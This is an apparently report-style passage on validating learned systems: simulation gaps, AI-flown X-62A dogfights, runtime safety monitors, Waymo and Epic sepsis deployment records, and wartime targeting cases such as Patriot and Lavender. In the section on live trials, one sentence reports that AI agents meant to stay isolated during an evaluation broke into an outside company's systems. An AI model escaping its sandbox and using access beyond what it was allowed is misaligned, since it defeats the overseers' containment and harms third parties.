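The simulation gap is the difference between a system's simulated and real performance in the same conditions. It can arise because the simulator leaves out something that a person would ignore but the network uses, such as a pattern of camera noise. Timing errors can also cause the gap. If simulated images reach the network a tenth of a second sooner than real ones, a drone that steers well in the simulator may oscillate in the air. The guidebook therefore favours running the system's actual software on its intended processors.

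Testers measure the gap between simulated and real performance by flying a drone on a sample of missions, recreating them in the simulator and comparing the results. If the drone finds its target on 90 of 100 simulated flights and 84 of the 100 matching real ones, the gap is 6 percentage points. Averages can hide differences in which flights fail. If the simulated drone fails on ten snowy flights and the real one fails on ten dusty flights, their scores are the same, but developers relying on the simulator would fix the wrong fault.

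Measuring the gap between simulated and real results can make simulation more useful. In the example, suppose the simulator and the real flights disagree only on the six failures that the simulator missed, and the drone then succeeds on 90 per cent of another 10,000 simulated flights with the same mix of conditions. Subtracting the six-point gap gives an estimate of 84 per cent for real flights, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4.7 points. The 100 real flights alone would give the same estimate with a margin of 7.2 points. The extra simulated flights reduce the margin by about a third, but only because the simulator was right about 94 of the 100 real flights.

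This correction works only for conditions that testers have also tried in live flight. The guidebook says that existing methods cannot validate a simulation where there are no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. But testers often need a simulator most for these conditions, such as an attack by many enemy weapons at once.

One partial answer is to build several simulators of increasing realism and check the simpler ones against the more realistic ones. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) proposes combining evidence from all levels of realism. It notes that this evidence is often split between organisations, because companies own the training data and the government may be unable to share sensitive mission data with them. Pooling the evidence would avoid duplicated work, but even the most realistic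 simulator needs checking against real flights.

### Learned pilots on a modified F-16

Tests on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft, are the best-documented case of learned agents moving from simulation to flight. Developers typically train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent flies many simulated fights and the training procedure makes the manoeuvres that earn rewards more likely. The agent can learn to exploit flaws in the simulator as readily as its opponent's mistakes.

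In August 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a simulated dogfighting contest, and the winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five matches. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agent had not yet learned to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Its task was therefore easier than a practice dogfight in real aircraft, which both pilots have to survive.

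AI agents from four development teams flew the X-62A in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). A safety pilot was on board, and the opponents and weapons were simulated. The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results, without giving figures. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the programme changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights.

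In September 2023 an AI agent flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose engagements. These were the first dogfights between an AI agent and a human pilot in real aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. In a DARPA video, an officer of the Air Force Test Pilot School, which operates the X-62A, said the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could switch the agent off but never needed to during the dogfights.

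These flights showed that learned agents could fly a fighter close to another aircraft, within limits set by people and with a pilot ready to take over. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, describes "knock-it-off" rules for stopping a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. The 21 flights do not establish a failure rate. The software kept changing, so they were not repeated trials of one system, and even 21 independent trials without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of about 13 per cent.

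The X-62A flights showed much less about combat. The Washington Times reported that neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won the dogfights. As of May 2025, the aircraft had no real sensors feeding its agents and had not flown in contested conditions or against uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An agent that receives its opponent's exact position doesn't have to find the opponent, a task that may take up most of a combat pilot's mission.

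The Test Pilot School closed part of this gap in April 2026. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents steered the X-62A using live data from an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights against a T-38 training jet. This is progress because the agents had to work with an imperfect sensor. But the company does not say how many intercepts the agents attempted, so its figure is not a success rate. The company also mentions no jamming or decoys.

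Lockheed Martin has also tested missile-evasion agents on the X-62A. In a statement quoted by The Aviationist (2026), the company described the tests as proof that people can monitor, understand and control such agents in real time. A safety pilot and a set of limits can support the claim about control. It is harder to show that people understand why an agent turned left, for the reasons found in the experiments on explanations.

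The X-62A is being fitted with a radar and more computing power, and agents have begun flying ordinary F-16s with an added control kit. Pilots can switch these F-16s between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) plans to use these F-16s to test several agents together in combat beyond visual range. Its outgoing programme manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of modern war.

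### How a runtime monitor works

The X-62A teams could revise an agent using flight data and fly the new version within hours. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's safety trip system with making this possible without new airworthiness problems. Such a system, called a runtime monitor, is a simple, separately verified component that checks a learned component during use and can override it. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

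Simplex pairs an untrusted controller with a simpler backup that engineers have verified. A monitor decides which of them flies the aircraft. To keep a jet above a minimum altitude, it repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as continuing a dive.
2. The monitor calculates the jet's path if it follows that command until the next check and then starts the backup manoeuvre, which levels the wings and pulls up.
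3. If the whole path stays above the minimum, the jet follows the learned controller's command.
4. If any of the path falls below the minimum, the backup takes over at once. The learned controller regains control only when the jet has a comfortable margin, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

The safe region is the set of states from which the backup can still recover. Suppose the minimum altitude is 10,000 feet and the jet is descending at 400 feet per second. The backup takes half a second to act and then accelerates the jet upwards at 64 feet per second squared, twice the acceleration of gravity. The jet loses 200 feet before the backup acts and another 400²/(2 × 64) = 1,250 feet before it levels out, so the backup must start at 11,450 feet or higher. If the jet is descending at 200 feet per second, about 10,410 feet is enough. The monitor therefore has to measure the rate of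 descent as well as the altitude.

If the jet starts in the safe region, it still has a way to recover after every check, whatever the learned controller does. This argument doesn't depend on how the controller works internally, whereas proofs for neural networks in control loops require analysing the network. Engineers therefore need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the equations that predict the jet's path, and they don't have to repeat this work when developers retrain the controller.

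A sudden takeover can ruin a manoeuvre that was almost safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler monitor on the X-62A. For the aircraft's current state x, it calculates

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ_b(θ, x)) }

Here φ_b(θ, x) is the state that the aircraft would reach after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The function h is at least zero while the aircraft is within its limits, and h_b is at least zero in a smaller region, such as steady level flight, where the backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. If h_I is at least zero, the aircraft could start the backup manoeuvre now, stay within its limits for T seconds and finish in that smaller region. As the aircraft approaches the edge of safety, the monitor gradually mixes more of the backup's command into the pilot's.

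Over five flights, Singletary and colleagues ran 14 tests with limits on altitude, acceleration and position. The monitor enforced the limits in every test, even when the pilot tried to break them. Because the monitor was supervising a human pilot, the tests did not cover the abrupt commands that a learned agent might give. On their own, 14 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. The mathematical argument provides most of the assurance, and the flights provide evidence that its model of the aircraft is accurate enough.

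A monitor also adds new ways for the system to fail. It may switch to the backup too late, or intervene so often that the aircraft cannot do its job. The Department of Defense tells testers to look for harmful interactions between the monitor, the learned component and the backup. If the backup is a person, testers must also check whether that person will be alert and quick enough to take over.

### What a monitor cannot check

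A runtime monitor works well for an aircraft's altitude and collision limits because instruments can measure how close the aircraft is to them, and engineers can use physics to predict its path and can verify an escape manoeuvre. A monitor that checked whether a person is a lawful target would need another classifier, because no instrument can measure that, and the second classifier would have the same problems as the first.

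Some monitors check whether an input looks unfamiliar or whether a tiny change to it would alter the output. These checks can catch some unreliable labels, but a clear picture of a farmer in a familiar landscape could pass both and still be labeled "soldier".

Holding fire is an obvious backup and usually protects the person in the picture, but it is hard to know when to use it. A monitor that held fire whenever a person appeared would be easy to verify, but it would stop the weapon from attacking people at all, which is a decision about what the weapon is for. Holding fire can also be dangerous, because a ship's crew may die if its defensive gun fails to shoot at an incoming missile.

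Engineers can still use a monitor to enforce narrower rules. It can block a weapon outside a set area, after a set time, near a listed hospital, or until a person has confirmed the attack. According to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the April 2026 trials on the X-62A included improved rules of this general kind, which keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users choose. Such rules can prevent many unlawful attacks without the monitor having to recognise that they are unlawful, but a person inside the permitted area may still be a civilian.

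### Faults in live trials

Live trials can reveal faults that arise between components. In August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy tests of drone boats. Off California, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit it and rode over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. A source told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software.

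Both accidents seem to have come from integration faults, which can occur even if each program passes its own tests. Reuters did not trace either accident to an error by a learned network, so they are weak evidence about machine learning. A runtime monitor is well suited to preventing a collision with a stalled boat if its sensors detect the boat and its commands reach the engine.

The test environment also needs validation. METR reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

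The US Army's aided target recognition is closer to the drone classifier. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2026 the Army tried it with an operational unit and used soldiers' comments to adapt it for drone missions. The developers train it on pictures from many environments to find hidden or camouflaged targets. ExecutiveGov gives no accuracy figures and mentions no faults, and a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona is still to come. Soldiers' comments can show whether the tool is convenient and fits their work, but soldiers may not notice the targets it misses. At Yuma, the Army could measure those misses by recording where every vehicle is and letting an opposing team choose its own camouflage.

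## Records of civil deployment: driverless cars and hospital software

A live trial lasts days or weeks, but once a system is in service, people can collect evidence about it for years. Public records show how learned systems in driverless cars and hospital software performed after people came to depend on them.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By June 2026 the taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below were calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

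| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |

The expected numbers depend on how Waymo builds its human benchmark. It starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, then keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road included in the comparison, which excludes freeways. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles, and the second rate is the fair one to compare with a taxi fleet's. Waymo then gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. The benchmark for injury crashes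 varies greatly by location, at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Waymo also raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers because police never hear about roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The adjustment relies on a national estimate that may be wrong for these cities, but the reduction is large either way.

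The figure for serious injuries is less precise because it rests on only three crashes, where 58 would be expected from the benchmark. Even if the benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent. The count could also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to confirm a serious injury and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get one in time. If the count doubled to six, the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

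Waymo's methods come from papers in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered the first 7.1 million miles, and every author contact listed is at Waymo. A later Waymo paper covered 56.7 million miles, and its abstract reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. Waymo (2025) described its first result for serious injuries, an 85 per cent reduction, as early evidence from a small number of events. Peer reviewers can check the method, but company authors still choose which comparisons to make. Waymo reduces this problem by publishing its mileage and the identifier of each crash report, so others can repeat the calculation.

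### Independent checks and objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, used a different method. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes of driverless and supervised test vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of them to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors and the company name on the car. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (95 per cent interval 60 to 75).

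The overall result is much more certain than the results for particular kinds of crash. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice, 91 per cent less often than human drivers. They had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent above the human one, but the interval runs from 62 per cent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Results also varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 3 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

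Companies write these crash reports themselves. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint on automated driving systems (ADS), Jang (2026) used a language model to identify from the reports which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only 7. Jang attributes this to the way operators describe events. Treating towing as a sign of severity, however, would make driverless cars look worse than they are. Only the reporting company's vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, because operators often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

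Another objection is that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that, among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was hurt in 14 per cent of those involving empty driverless cars, 44 per cent of those involving driverless cars with passengers, and 66 per cent of comparable crashes involving human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reason to think that empty cars do not explain most of the reduction in crashes, although they do make the injury figures look better.

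Several researchers told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that they were not convinced the cars are safer. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objected that Waymo drives mostly on slower city streets. This is a bigger problem for the IIHS study than for Waymo's own benchmark, which adjusts for area but not for the speed limit of each street. In the IIHS study, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes but only 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants companies to disclose how much help remote staff give the cars. Waymo points to an outside audit of its remote assistance, but an audit of procedures does not show how many crashes the staff prevented.

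There is much less data on other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless fleets with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, but Cruise had a significantly higher one, so Waymo's results do not represent the whole industry. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not mileage. This makes it impossible to calculate a crash rate for companies that keep their mileage private, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

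### Too few deaths to compare

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in 50 million miles of driving by Waymo's cars. Human drivers on the same kinds of road were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as they were would have had about a one in three chance of going that distance without a death.

Zipper reported that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes after 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this rate is higher than the national average of one death per 80 million miles. But two crashes are compatible with a true rate between one per 18 million miles and one per 520 million. The national average also counts deaths, while Waymo's figure counts its vehicles in fatal crashes, and these can differ because a two-car crash that kills one person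 puts two vehicles in a fatal crash.

Waymo's cars have now driven 271 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need a billion miles, and he had earlier estimated two billion. Waymo also says it has driven too few miles to report a separate result on deaths.

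Small counts can skew comparisons against Waymo as well as in its favor. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of serious and fatal crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that a single crash accounts for a third of the evidence. Without it, the ratio would be about 1.

### School buses

Koopman wants companies to restart their count of safe miles after each major software update, because a new version might drive worse. Waymo replies that it tests every major update on the road and in simulation. But in 2025, its cars repeatedly passed school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing.

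*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation from the recall documents that it had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had stopped for a bus could therefore register itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The recall covered more than 3,000 vehicles running software released from 20 August until the 5 November release. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November. It had received 12 citations in less than two months but reported no collisions.

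On this account, the cars recognised the buses, and the fault came from two requirements that are sensible separately, to stop for a school bus and to keep out of its way. A tester could check each requirement and find nothing wrong, especially if the test ended once the car had stopped. To find the fault, a test must keep the bus stationary for long enough after the car stops, with the car positioned where its software classifies it as an obstruction. Even then, if the car drove on in 1 of every 1,000 such encounters, testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

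Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem either, because no crash had happened. The evidence came from cameras that school districts had mounted on their buses to catch human drivers. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 the district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations and the district in Atlanta had documented nine. The violations in Austin continued after the recall.

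One of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No" and the car drove past, according to investigators' preliminary findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The assistant was part of the system and needed testing too, because a change to the driving software would not prevent such a mistake.

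In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging if the districts' cameras kept recording, but schools were closed for the summer during part of that period.

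### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients in 2021. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so guessing would give 0.5. At the alert threshold their hospital used, the model caught only 33 per cent of sepsis cases. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three outside studies and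 found an AUC of 0.65. AUCs from individual outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests three reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by following the doctor without giving any useful warning. Epic had also compared the predictions with outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria, so those labels were doubtful. And a model fitted to patients at some hospitals may not suit patients at others.

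In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same health systems. Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were realistic this time.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model still produces many false alerts. When researchers set the threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. The 60 per cent figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because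 Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of the cases there.

Waymo could update its whole fleet within weeks, but hospitals decide for themselves when to replace a model. In August 2025, three years after the second version came out, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

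### Medical devices and approved updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that it classes as a medical device, such as a program that looks for tumours on scans. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this route does not require prospective testing, in which researchers plan a study and then follow new patients. The older product may never have been tested this way either.

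By August 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices, 78 per cent of them for radiology. Only three had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes, according to the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. A device can read scans accurately without helping patients, for example if doctors would have found the same tumours anyway.

Weak validation may also make recalls more likely. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, found that missing information about clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with recalls. The link may not be causal, since devices without published studies may differ in other ways. The study found few formal market withdrawals. A recall often means that the product is corrected and stays in use, as happened with Waymo.

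Retraining a device may change every weight, as described earlier. Reviewing each new version from scratch would be slow, so a 2022 law lets the FDA approve some updates in advance, and the agency published final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that lists the changes it expects to make, describes the data and tests it will use to check them, and assesses their risks. For example, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain a tumour detector on images from a new scanner if the new version misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed test set. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release that update without a new application, but the plan would not cover using the detector for a different disease.

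This is a sensible compromise, because the manufacturer has to set the pass mark before seeing the results. But the tests cover only the failures that the plan's writers thought of. Waymo's engineers could have followed a similar plan and still released the school-bus fault if none of the agreed tests made a car wait behind a bus.

### What learning from use requires

People can learn from a deployed system only if they find out what happened. A crash leaves damage and usually a witness, whereas in war often nobody can inspect the target. Hospitals record outcomes, but the software can influence them. The 2026 study counts a patient as having sepsis only if the patient was tested for infection, received antibiotics and had organ damage. An alert that prompts a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics can therefore help cause the patient to be counted. If early treatment then prevents organ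 damage, the patient isn't counted, and a useful alert is recorded as false.

Past results are also a better guide when conditions change slowly. Traffic in Phoenix next year will probably resemble traffic this year. But none of Waymo's cities in the comparison gets much snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new places. Hospitals can check for such differences by testing a model on their own patients before they rely on it.

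Mandatory reports make it harder for a company to publish only its good results. The federal crash reports let IIHS check Waymo independently, although IIHS still needed the mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily. Epic employees gave Wong and colleagues the company's accuracy figures for the second version in a video meeting.

Someone must also be able to take a product out of service. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise taxi that dragged them 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and regulators later fined the company for not being fully truthful about the incident. General Motors, Cruise's parent, closed the company in 2024.

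Deployment records do not explain why failures happen. NHTSA has dates and videos of the school-bus violations, but Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency is still trying to identify the causes of the violations that occurred after the recall. Records also cannot show what would have happened with a different driver. When a Waymo car hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, it had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6. Waymo used a model to estimate that an attentive human would have hit the child at 14 miles per hour. The estimate appears to assume the same starting speed, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school. NHTSA is examining how the cars should behave there.

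A long safe record is weakest as evidence against rare disasters that affect many vehicles at once. Crash rates per mile treat each mile as a separate trial, but Waymo's cars share software and depend on the same support staff. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at the same time and blocked major intersections. A faulty update could also reach the whole fleet within days, and millions of safe miles under the previous version would be little help in predicting how many cars would fail together.

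## Case reports from war

War has no real equivalent of Waymo's crash reports or hospitals' patient records. Armed forces publish few inquiries, and most of what the public knows about targeting software comes from journalists citing unnamed sources. The best-documented mistakes are more than twenty years old and came from a system that did not learn from data.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks flying objects, its software classifies them, and its batteries fire missiles at those classed as threats. Engineers wrote the classification rules by hand, so Patriot is not a machine-learning system. It is useful here because official inquiries examined its errors, whereas armed forces have published nothing comparable about the newer systems used in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.

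During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US jet, and the pilot, believing the battery was an enemy one, bombed its radar, according to Fox News.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, published only a short summary of its classified report. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the panel counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot shot down only about one in 20,000 of these flights, yet friendly aircraft accounted for two of its 11 engagements, or 18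 per cent, because enemy missiles were so rare. The drone classifier had a precision of only 15 per cent for the same reason.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the first loss. Patriot's software recognised radar-seeking missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado's descent towards its base in Kuwait met these criteria. The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display.

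The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and the inquiry found that they followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when the aircraft's path changed.

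The software did what its criteria required, so this was a failure of validation, not verification. The inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a personal account of the second loss. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept launchers on standby so that people could check again before firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers "to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the missile but hit the F-18. The Army's inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer, who had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley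 thinks this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Some of these weaknesses were known before the war. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air-defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks, not for skies with many friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system built to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Early studies had found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft.

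The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful about this, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within a minute, and the F-18 was lost while commanders were trying to add a human check. But he accepts that only a highly automated system could cope with many missiles arriving at once. The Army has since changed Patriot training and increased oversight of firing decisions, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

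### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *Lavender*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, described an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The magazine reported that the system marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. The account relies on six Israeli intelligence officers, according to Common Dreams. None was named, and no public inquiry has tested their claims.

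The investigation's best-known figure is an error rate of about 10 per cent. In a passage that iSideWith reproduces, the officers said that intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. The staff found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. The army then authorised officers to adopt its lists automatically, about two weeks into the war.

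A random sample was a reasonable way to start. If the staff checked 400 people and found 40 errors, the 95 per cent interval for the error rate would be about 7 to 13 per cent. If the sample was representative of all 37,000 people, a rate of 10 per cent would mean that about 3,700 were wrongly marked. The sample could not show how many militants Lavender missed, because it included only people the system had selected.

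The meaning of "error" is a bigger problem than the size of the sample. The checkers reportedly looked at whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil government and employed civilians. Under the laws of war, a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is normally a civilian, but a checker asked only about affiliation might count Lavender as correct for flagging that clerk. One of the officers told +972 that it was unclear how close to Hamas somebody had to be to count as a member. The checkers also had no certain answers and had to judge from other intelligence, so the 90 per cent measures how often Lavender agreed with analysts.

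The figure also depends on when the staff took the sample. An officer said the number of people marked kept changing as the army changed its threshold for membership. Lowering the threshold adds people about whom the evidence is weaker, so a check made at a higher threshold would underestimate the errors at a lower one.

According to the +972 text quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man with the same name as a militant. The error rate also leaves out everyone else in the building. The officers told +972 that the army at first allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, so most of the people killed in a strike could be civilians even if Lavender had identified the target correctly.

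The Israeli army denies much of this account. It told the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts in advance, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants who could be attacked, and denied using AI to identify terrorists. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes the army's statement that information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of a CNN report, says the army claims to review targets carefully before strikes and denies causing excessive civilian casualties.

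The two accounts differ mainly on what officers did with Lavender's output. If officers approved its entries without checking further, they were using the database as a targeting system. The army could settle part of the dispute by publishing how it drew the sample, what the checkers counted as an error, and how often officers rejected a name, but it has not.

### Guidance software on Ukrainian drones

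Both sides in Ukraine attack vehicles with small drones that a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. The radio link often fails just before impact, because of jamming or because the drone drops behind a hill, so guidance software takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software finds it in each new video frame and steers towards it.

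Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to around 70 or 80 per cent. At those rates, a unit would need one or two drones for each target instead of five to ten. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time and that new pilots might manage only 10 per cent. The official predicted that drones with AI could reach about 80 per cent.

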